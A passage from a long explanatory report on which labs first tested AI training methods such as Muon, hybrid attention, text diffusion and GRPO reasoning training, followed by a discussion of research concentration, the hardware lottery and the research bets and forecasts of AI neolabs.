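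Other labs followed within about a year. DeepSeek chose Muon for most of V4 because it converged faster and trained more stably, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. V4 needed no equivalent of Moonshot's second fix because its attention design already limits the scores. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 use a refinement that treats each attention head separately. Microsoft used Muon for its 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

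Claims that one optimizer beats another depend heavily on tuning. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a newer variant of Muon over 81 small runs and found that most of its reported gain disappeared once the researchers tuned ordinary Muon as carefully. A small advantage remained and grew with model size. Moonshot's 52% figure may also somewhat overstate Muon's advantage, although several competitors with their own test results have since chosen Muon too.

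### Linear attention and state-space hybrids

Full attention compares each new token's query q with the key k of every earlier token, so its arithmetic grows with the square of a text's length, and the cache of keys k and values v grows with every token. Linear attention drops the softmax, the step that turns comparisons into percentages. The sum can then be rearranged:

Σ (q·k_s)·v_s = (Σ v_s·k_sᵀ)·q = S·q

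The sum runs over earlier tokens s. The model stores the matrix S instead of the earlier keys and values, and S stays the same size however long the text is. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, S has 16,384 numbers per attention head. Full attention would store 25.6 million per head for a text of 100,000 tokens.

The saving comes from blending all earlier tokens, so the model can't look up one of them exactly. The version that MiniMax used, Lightning Attention, also fades old information at a fixed rate. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives its update as S_t = γ·S_{t−1} + v_t·k_tᵀ. If γ is 0.99, a token 100 steps back keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps back keeps almost nothing. State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state, but take their update rule from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

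University researchers did most of the early work on alternatives to full attention, including a linear Transformer in 2020 and Mamba, from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, in December 2023. Labs then built hybrids that keep some attention for exact lookup. Google DeepMind published Griffin, which combines a recurrent state with attention to nearby tokens, in February 2024. A month later AI21, an Israeli startup, released Jamba, which has one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Griffin's largest version had 14 billion parameters, and Jamba had 52 billion.

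MiniMax went much further in January 2025 with MiniMax-Text-01, a 456-billion-parameter model that mixes Lightning Attention with full attention. That October it released M2 with full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

Small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax built a new test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even bigger model, or what other weaknesses the hybrid had. Telling a real difference from noise also took far more compute on harder tasks, which was a problem for a method meant to save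 compute.

The software was also less mature. Sun found that chips running linear attention spent much of their time waiting for memory, even though in theory the method needs less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens. Linear attention was also more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, and MiniMax had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on M1, an earlier hybrid.

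MiniMax published no scores showing the linear hybrid's failure, so the evidence for it is the company's own account. It did publish scores for another design it tried for M2, in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding several facts in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
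| Finding several facts in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a language taught in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Retail customer-service tasks | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Telecom customer-service tasks | 32.5 | 21.0 |

On these results, a lab that tested only short texts would have adopted the hybrid. But MiniMax made its hybrid by converting a model already trained with full attention and continuing to train it. Sun thinks such a model has already learned to attend to distant text in ways that later training can hardly change, so a hybrid trained from the start might do better. Xiaomi reports in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that its sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head could learn to attend to nothing. Sun had said that the lack of this ability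 did not cause MiniMax's problem, so the two labs disagree, and neither has published a test that would settle it.

Many readers took Sun's post as a rejection of all forms of attention that use less compute. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher whose team was building hybrids, objected that MiniMax had never rejected them all. Sun had written that MiniMax was still working on the problem and expected the benefits to grow as texts got longer.

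In June 2026, MiniMax returned to attention that uses less compute, this time with a different method. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a small extra component that scores blocks of earlier tokens, after which the model applies ordinary attention only to the best-scoring blocks. Unlike in the linear version, every earlier token remains available for exact lookup. M3 uses this method in 57 of its 60 layers. For texts of a million tokens, MiniMax reports that M3 uses a twentieth of M2's compute per token and generates text 15 times as fast.

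Alibaba and Moonshot kept linear attention. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet from Qwen3-Next in September 2025 onward. In this design, which came from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, the model controls how much it forgets at each token and can overwrite an old entry instead of adding to it. Moonshot published its own refinement, Kimi Delta Attention, the next month and tried it in a 48-billion-parameter model before building it into the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure also reflects a sparser mixture of experts, better data and another architectural change, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention.

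Both labs use three linear layers for every layer of full or compressed attention, while Jamba and MiniMax-Text-01 used seven. This doubles the share of layers that do exact lookup, which may be part of why these hybrids worked at a scale where MiniMax's fell short. Their better update rules may also have helped.

Hybrids of all kinds have become common. Tan and colleagues found none among six documented releases in 2022 and 2023, nine among 25 in 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 in 2026 up to September. Five of the eleven strong open models they examined use linear layers, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which came out a month after Kimi K3 and uses Moonshot's version of these layers. All eleven can still look up individual tokens.

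### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. In training, the lab picks a random number t between 0 and 1, hides each token of a text with probability t, and trains the model to recover the hidden ones. To write, the model starts at t = 1 and moves down to 0. In the usual version, a pass that moves from t to a lower value s fills in each remaining blank with probability (t − s)/t. With ten equal passes, the first fills in a tenth of the blanks on average, the second a ninth of those left, and the last fills in the rest.

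Diffusion models are attractive for their speed. An ordinary model needs 1,000 passes to write 1,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 50. Each diffusion pass processes all 1,000 positions, so the total arithmetic can be larger. But chips process many positions at once very efficiently, whereas an ordinary model spends much of its time reading stored data between tokens.

Diffusion language models train less efficiently than ordinary ones. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, fitted scaling laws to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP. For the same compute, the best diffusion model is smaller than the best ordinary model and trains on two to five times as much text. Diffusion makes up some of this disadvantage when new text is scarce, because hiding different tokens each time makes repeated text more useful. Ni and colleagues estimate that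 a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it started to get worse.

Companies and universities both developed the method early on, though it is often described as a university idea that companies picked up. Google researchers described diffusion for text with hidden tokens in 2021. The 2023 and 2024 papers that Ni and colleagues credit with the theoretical foundation came mostly from universities, including Stanford, but one came from Google DeepMind. The first large model that anyone trained from scratch and documented was LLaDA, which Renmin University of China and the Chinese company Ant Group published in February 2025. Training it took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost $110,000 to $220,000 at today's prices. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, but Ni and colleagues calculate that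 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would have been the best use of that compute.

Inception, a startup, launched its commercial model Mercury in the same month. Stefano Ermon, one of its founders, co-authored the Stanford paper. Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, that May, and ByteDance published one later in the year.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely used reasoning model, but most of the ideas behind its training were already public when OpenAI announced it in September 2024. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out their working. That year, a team from Stanford and Google also published a simpler training loop, in which a model learned from its own worked solutions when they reached the right answer. OpenAI combined and scaled such ideas, but it published no recipe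 and hid o1's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model two months later, and R1 in January 2025, with open weights and a paper. For a version called R1-Zero, it skipped the usual first stage of training on long written-out solutions. Instead, it applied reinforcement learning directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model and scored answers with fixed rules. R1-Zero still developed long reasoning and self-checking. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on the Kimi K2 paper, describes this emergence of reasoning as R1's main feature.

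DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, also reduced the cost. Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an attempt was likely to be. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem with each other:

weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores is the only change from the basic reinforcement learning formula. With 4 right attempts out of 16, the division changes the weights from +0.75 and −0.25 to +1.73 and −0.58. The lab doesn't need to train or store a separate value model. DeepSeek later estimated that turning V3's base model into R1 cost about $294,000 in chip time, roughly 5% of the cost of V3's final run.

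The dates suggest that DeepSeek did more than copy o1. It published GRPO, which it used for a mathematics model, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Two months would also have been very little time to build a reasoning model from scratch. But o1 showed that the approach worked at scale, which was valuable evidence for a lab deciding how to spend a small budget. OpenAI also alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

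R1 had more influence than o1 on how other labs trained, since they could read how it worked. Alibaba's Qwen3 used GRPO within months.

### Sorting the cases

The table treats a test as public if the lab described or released the model.

| Method | First proposal | First large public test | First notable release | Labs that dropped or passed over it | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | MIT and Toronto, 1991; modern form by Google, 2017 | Google, by 2021 | Mixtral, 2023, or GPT-4 if the reports are right | Google for PaLM and Meta for Llama 3; both adopted it later | Frontier lab first |
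| Muon | Speed-run entrants, 2024 | Moonshot, February 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | None known | Smaller groups first |
| Linear attention and state-space hybrids | Universities, from 2020 | AI21, March 2024 | Jamba, March 2024 | MiniMax, October 2025 | Smaller groups first, with an early test at Google DeepMind |
| Diffusion language models | Google, 2021 | Renmin University and Ant Group, February 2025 | Mercury, February 2025 | None known | Mixed |
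| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Several groups, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 | o1, September 2024 | None known | Frontier lab first |

The two methods that frontier labs tried first both benefited from scale early on. Google had the chips to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters when few others did, and reinforcement learning needed a base model good enough to learn to reason. Muon showed benefits in training runs that cost a few dollars. Hybrids were also cheap to start on but expensive to evaluate, and the companies that paid for large tests were startups and Chinese labs with a strong reason to make long texts cheaper to process.

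Five cases is a small sample, and all five methods became well known. A list like this would leave out methods that a small lab proposed and every larger lab rejected.

### Earlier work that nobody published

Frontier labs now publish little about their methods, so the public record probably overstates how often smaller labs were first. Suppose frontier labs were first to test seven of ten methods but published only two of those tests, and smaller labs published on the other eight methods. Smaller labs would then appear to have been first with eight of the ten, although they were first with only three.

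Labs sometimes reveal private tests by accident. MiniMax's failed sliding-window experiment is public because MiniMax mistakenly left the code in M2's release, and users asked why the model didn't use it. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models, which let anyone see that they alternate full attention with attention to nearby tokens. Sun wrote that the structure surprised his team, which had already rejected something similar. OpenAI had used this kind of attention as early as GPT-3, but until the release outsiders couldn't tell whether it still did.

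Timing can also reveal earlier private work. Training and testing a large model takes months, so a lab that releases one soon after an outside paper had probably started before reading it. Google showed Gemini Diffusion three months after LLaDA and Mercury appeared, and its researchers had been publishing on text diffusion since 2021. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 also suggests earlier private work, so timing can shift credit towards smaller labs too.

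Unpublished work is unlikely to change the conclusion that frontier labs were first to try mixture of experts and reasoning. It could change which labs came first on Muon and hybrids. Keller Jordan joined OpenAI shortly after publishing Muon, so at least one frontier lab knew the method well by the time Moonshot reported its results, but OpenAI has not said whether it trains models with Muon. Google, which published Griffin, may have run larger hybrids that it never described. Tan and colleagues' inventory can't help here because it covers only models with public documentation.

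Even if a frontier lab tested Muon or a large hybrid first, Moonshot and Alibaba did not learn about the method from that test. Moonshot cites the speed-run work for its optimizer, and it published the problems it had scaling the optimizer up, where DeepSeek, Z.ai and Microsoft could read about them. For a lab with limited compute, the first public result matters more than an earlier private one, because only a public result can save it from running the test itself.

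## Universities and research startups that pursue other directions

Muon, mixture of experts and the other methods that spread did so because some lab paid for a large test, which most proposals never get. Frontier labs tend to prefer changes to a recipe they already trust, and labs such as DeepSeek look for methods that will save compute in their next model. Universities have traditionally worked on ideas further from current practice. Since 2024 investors have also funded such work through neolabs, startups that put long-term AI research ahead of products.

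### Whether computer science research has narrowed

Universities can't fill this role if their researchers mostly work on the same things as the companies. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how varied computer science research is, using 7.2 million papers published by companies as well as universities between 1990 and 2025.

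For each paper, they picked the ten words that best distinguished its abstract from others of the same year, then counted how many papers shared each word. From these counts they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every word is equally common and approaches 1 when a few words dominate. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 for decades, began to rise in 2017, the year Google researchers published the Transformer, and reached 0.33 by 2025. As a rough illustration, if the most popular fifth of the words were all equally common, and so were the rest, that fifth would have gone from 46% of all uses to 53%.

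Two other analyses also found narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared pairs of papers and found that computer science papers, unlike those in physics and mathematics, are growing more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI papers into 150 topics and found that deep learning dominates, though it dates the rapid rise of deep learning topics to about 2012, five years before the Gini coefficient began to change.

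In measures based on abstracts, papers that share only wording can appear to share subjects. Health and life science papers also seemed to converge after 2022, but much of the effect disappeared when the researchers who did the first of these analyses removed 105 stock phrases. Stock phrases could also explain some of the later rise in the Gini coefficient, but the rise began five years before ChatGPT, so AI-written abstracts can't have started it.

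Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers' moves between fields. They labelled each author in each year as working in AI, systems or theory, whichever accounted for most of the author's papers, and counted 918,862 changes of label. Of these, 53.81% were moves into AI, but a researcher who alternates between AI and systems adds moves in both directions, so alternation alone would put about half of all moves into AI. Even if all of the remaining 424,000 or so moves, which ended in systems or theory, had been departures from AI, arrivals would have exceeded departures by about 70,000 over 36 years. The AI label is also broad, including fuzzy logic and face recognition, so a move into AI isn't necessarily a move to language models.

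AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, so the share of papers outside AI fell from 60% to about 45%. But if the total number of papers published each year grew by more than a third, computer scientists still published more papers outside AI in 2025 than in 2017. The number of these papers may matter more than their share for the supply of unusual ideas.

The study describes the researchers most likely to switch to AI as mid-career, with the probability peaking at age 31.8. But its supplement measures age from a researcher's first paper, so most people are in their fifties at the peak. If so, senior researchers, who are best placed to train students in other directions, are particularly likely to leave those directions.

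### The rise and exhaustion of ideas

The study's boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the ideas the next one would need. To test it, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers in both that year and the next. It counts as dead after three years without reaching that level, but it can come back. Active ideas are those that have been established and are not currently dead.

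The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, and declined after each jump. The researchers then fitted the number of active ideas V in year t with a curve that levels off at a ceiling:

V(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, K sets the height of the ceiling above it, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. For years after t_d, they multiplied the curve by e^(−d(t − t_d)), which makes it fall at a rate d. They fitted the curve separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of active ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and sharply after the Transformer.

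The curve has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six annual counts. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points, so the good fit for that period is very weak evidence. The rise and fall in the share of new nouns is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the curve.

Nouns are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the scaling laws was one of the most valuable findings of its decade, but stating it required no new noun. A product name, however, counts as an idea once enough papers mention it. The ten-paper threshold also stays fixed while the field grows, so more obscure words pass it each year, which may explain part of the rising ceiling. The pattern held when the researchers used a different program to find nouns and when they used phrases instead of single words, but phrases share most of these problems.

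The evidence for exhaustion is weakest for the period since large language models arrived in 2022, which the researchers call too short for a definite claim. Their data stop in December 2025, and a noun counts as established in 2024 only if it appears in ten papers in 2025, so late additions to the 2025 record could still raise the final figures.

A repeat of the analysis in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, tested whether corporate influence on computer science explained the result. New ideas rose and fell in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, an imaging method that came out of academic labs, and again, more weakly, after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Concentration therefore doesn't seem to require companies. But AlphaFold also revived old ideas by making long-unsolved problems solvable, which suggests that a breakthrough can restore variety as well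 as reduce it.

### Whether concentration does harm

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that most science consists of working out the consequences of one accepted framework. On that view, it is sensible for a field to converge on its best method. The marginal rule for compute supports the same conclusion, since researchers who all see the largest gains in one place have good reason to work there. Lu and colleagues reply that a field can exploit its current framework while keeping enough variety to build the next one, and that nobody can tell in advance which neglected line of work will matter.

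That reply is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that a less varied field makes fewer breakthroughs. The three breakthroughs it lists, AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and large language models in 2022, came five years apart. The Gini coefficient was still flat before the first two, so only the third came after the narrowing began. The study's best evidence that narrowing does harm is historical. Neural networks, which now dominate AI, spent decades as a minority interest that most of the field had given up on.

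Researchers also disagree about whether the field loses new ideas as research moves from universities to companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies in which papers by companies, alone or with universities, concentrate on a few tasks and methods. It also cites an estimate that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry. But *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers, which found that company papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both findings can be right if companies explore fewer directions but get further in each.

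Peer review affects which unusual work gets published. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. The changing mix of venues may explain part of the drop, because most of the 45 venues joined the data only in 2023 or 2024, and only the ICLR conference has reviews from every year.

Some conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more, and Lu and colleagues simulated the effect. In their model of 100 scientists, five prolific authors with similar tastes came to dominate the reviewing, and accepted papers clustered around those tastes. The model penalises a paper 7.5 times as heavily for differing from the reviewer's taste as for straying from its author's expertise, so the result follows largely from the assumptions. The researchers present the simulation only as proof that this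 can happen.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, who has also argued that scaling is slowly dying, proposed another reason why a field converges. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the standard training method, backpropagation, by the 1960s, and the design that later transformed image recognition by the 1980s. Deep networks still took about three decades to gain acceptance. Training them is mostly multiplying large matrices, which the general-purpose processors of the time did slowly because they worked through instructions one at a time and fetched data over a single channel. In the 2000s, researchers began to train networks on graphics chips (GPUs), which were built for video games and do many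 simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules, and writing a neural network in either was awkward. Hooker thinks this partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

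Since then the same forces have favoured neural networks. Chip designers now build hardware for large matrix multiplications because they know customers will need it. Hooker cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects and the spatial relations between an object's parts. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but performed far worse on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

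A method that is poorly matched to existing chips can take more chip time than a Transformer even if it needs fewer FLOP. If a new method needs half as many FLOP to reach the same loss but runs at only 10% of a chip's peak speed, against the Transformer's 40%, it takes twice as many chip-hours. Its compute multiplier is then 2 measured in FLOP but 0.5 measured in chip-hours. Every test also takes more chip time than the FLOP count suggests, which matters most to groups with small budgets. DeepSeek's rejected number format and MiniMax's linear attention both ran into this kind of mismatch.

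*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the Transformer, whose main operations are matrix multiplications that GPUs do well. An efficient design attracts more benchmarks, better software and more investment, which make it more efficient still, until its dominance looks inevitable. The paper accepts that this does not prove the alternatives were better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion as a possible loser, though the example is doubtful because text diffusion already suits GPUs well. The paper also notes that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that work now.

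Hooker admits that nobody can easily test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The history of neural networks shows that a good idea can go decades without suitable chips, but it doesn't show how many of today's neglected ideas are good. Building a chip to find out was already expensive in 2020, when she estimated that a new design cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years.

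### What the neolabs bet on

University groups can rarely pay to escape the hardware lottery, but some neolabs can. How much money neolabs have depends on which companies count as neolabs, and sources differ. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 labs founded over two years. Computer scientist Oren Etzioni's GeekWire column, *The Virgin Unicorns*, covers about a dozen. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 in *The Rise of the NeoLab*. Another investor, Leonis Capital, found 119, according to 新浪科技's Chinese-language article *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

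| Who counted | Labs | Money raised | Average per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni | about 12 | over $29 billion | $2.4 billion |
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Radical Ventures | over 40 | $40 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

The dozen companies on Etzioni's list raised more than The Economist's 29 labs mainly because his list includes Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos that has raised $16.2 billion. By The Economist's count, at most ten of the 29 labs had released a commercial product. Only slightly more than half had published code, and much of it was for research demonstrations.

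The amount of money neolabs raise is weak evidence of whether their ideas work. Leonis Capital compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they can sell anything. Biotechnology investors can revalue a company after each stage of clinical trials, but neolabs have no agreed milestones. Investors therefore judge a lab by who founded it, who agrees to join it and how much other investors will pay.

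Flapping Airplanes wants to train models with less data and compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised $1 billion in October, less than a year after it started, and has no product. If it spent all of that on tests costing 1% of GPT-4.5's final run each, it could afford about 250, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI could have afforded in 2025 with a main run of the same size. Its budget is still far larger than a university group's.

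The argument for data efficiency is that people need little data to learn. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* uses driving as an example. Learners in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The comparison is partly unfair because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects move.

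Flapping Airplanes is also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which could make unusual methods practical to test. Its co-founder Asher Spector says that getting 10% more out of each chip would be enormously valuable. That gain is a multiplier of 1.1, smaller than the 1.2 that Amodei says frontier companies often find, so every large lab already does this kind of work. The company's work on learning from far less data is more distinctive, but it has not yet shown results.

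**AMI Labs**, the startup of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is betting on world models. These are systems that learn to predict how the world behaves and what an action will do to it. LeCun's design, called JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next and ignores detail that doesn't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves behind a car. In simplified form, training reduces

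loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the visible part of a video and y is a hidden part. E is a network that turns either into a short list of numbers, and P predicts the hidden part's list from the visible part's, so the model never has to draw the missing pixels. E could give the same list for every input, which would make the loss zero while teaching the model nothing, so training needs extra measures to prevent this. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

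**Ineffable Intelligence**, the startup of David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, is betting on reinforcement learning from experience. Unlike the developers of reasoning models, Silver doesn't want to start from human writing. He calls human data a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn from what they do. A classic algorithm of this kind, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from each situation s, and corrects it after every step:

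V(s) ← V(s) + α·(r + V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is any reward received, s′ is the next situation and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next move. With α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. It can learn from every move this way, without waiting for the game to end or seeing a human game.

DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It could play millions of games because the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Most real tasks have neither property, and real-world trials are slow. A good world model could help by letting a system simulate its actions before taking them, so the approaches of AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence may depend on each other.

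Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, hasn't disclosed its research direction. Sutskever thinks AI has returned to an age of research, but he told an interviewer only that he had "some ideas that I think are promising". Semafor's *Nvidia's frothy bet on Safe Superintelligence* reports that the company says it has made a breakthrough but has shared no details. Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company in July 2026, bringing Nvidia's total investment to about $8 billion, though much of that money will go back to Nvidia to pay for chips. Outsiders can't judge whether the company is exploring something new or a variation on what the large labs already do.

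Pathway, a smaller startup, shows that a company can pursue other directions without secrecy. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*, its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argues that Transformers are badly suited to learning over time and that reasoning shouldn't have to happen in words. Pathway has published a model with 150 million parameters built on a different architecture. The model is small enough for other groups to check its results, but they would still have to test whether its advantage holds in much larger models.

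### Whether neolabs explore first

Several of the best-known neolabs are continuing work that began inside a frontier lab or another large company.

| Lab | Main bet | Earlier work at a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from less data and compute | Large labs pursue the same savings |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict compressed descriptions | Meta's V-JEPA 2 |
| Emulate | World models | Google DeepMind's Genie 3 |
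| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | DeepMind's AlphaZero |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Pathway | An architecture that keeps learning | None known |

Emulate is the clearest case. Three members of DeepMind's world-model team founded it in August 2026, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). One of them, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments from a written description. DeepMind had built and shown Genie 3 before Emulate was founded.

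DeepMind is also still working on world models. At the start of 2025 it announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", and Transformer reports that several other frontier companies are working on world models. DeepMind's systems generate the world they simulate, whereas LeCun's predict only a description of it. So AMI Labs is betting against DeepMind's approach as well as against language models. If generating every frame wastes little compute, DeepMind's approach should win, since DeepMind can scale it further.

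According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), researchers who leave AI labs take with them their judgment about which ideas to pursue and their experience of running enormous experiments. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) says investors value founders who know what works at scale. This knowledge comes from large tests that frontier labs paid for and seldom published, so a startup with such founders can avoid some failures that a university group would have to discover for itself.

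Researchers also leave large companies that won't back their direction. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that LeCun had clashed with Meta's leadership over research. Meta had tested his idea, but he needed outside investors to make it a company's main project. In such cases, the large company explores the direction first, but the startup is the first to commit to it.

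The founders of Flapping Airplanes and Inception, the text diffusion startup, came from universities. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026 reports that Flapping Airplanes deliberately hires newcomers who would otherwise have started a PhD or gone into finance. The company had 11 employees at the time, including an 18-year-old still at school. These startups are the best evidence that outsiders are the first to explore new research directions, but they also draw people away from universities. Stefano Ermon, the Stanford professor who co-founded Inception, said he had never seen so much turnover in his ten years of teaching, and worried that there would be fewer people to train the next generation.

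Researchers also move from neolabs to frontier labs. Thinking Machines, a neolab founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January. A frontier lab can therefore acquire a neolab's knowledge by hiring its researchers, often before the neolab has published anything.

Some neolabs are pursuing the same directions as the large labs. Thinking Machines has released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, and Reflection AI has released an open-weight language model, Beam 1.0. Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026, aims to automate research, which OpenAI and Anthropic are already trying to do.

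### When neolabs might reach the frontier

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* when six of these labs would first have a frontier model. It counts a released model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index, and an unreleased one if reporting and independent experts indicate that it is that good.

| Lab | Median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile | Forecast compute at the end of 2028 |
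|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 gigawatts |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 gigawatts |
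| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 gigawatts |

Even the largest compute figure is about a tenth of the ten gigawatts that OpenAI is building towards. Beam 1.0 scored 30 on one widely used index when the fifth-place score was 54, and Inkling scores about 25 on the same index.

The ranges are too wide for the exact dates to mean much. Safe Superintelligence's range spans nearly 12 years, and the forecasts for Discovery Loop predate its first funding round. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news aggregator, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that the company had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people.

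The forecast is also a poor test of the more unusual labs. AMI Labs isn't building a language model, so a good world model from it might never appear on a text leaderboard. FutureSearch acknowledges this and says the first sign of success would come from an area its questions don't cover. For AMI Labs, that could mean robots that handle unfamiliar objects more reliably than those trained by other methods.

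FutureSearch argues that investing in neolabs makes sense only if language models level off and AI doesn't soon speed up its own development. But an investor could also profit if a frontier lab bought a neolab or its technology. Flapping Airplanes, for example, plans to sell its methods to other companies. The argument is stronger for neolabs that intend to overtake the frontier on their own. If AI agents let OpenAI or Anthropic test many more ideas, they could also test neolabs' ideas, with far more compute. A neolab that needs until the 2030s to prove its method would then run the risk that a large lab had already tested the same idea.
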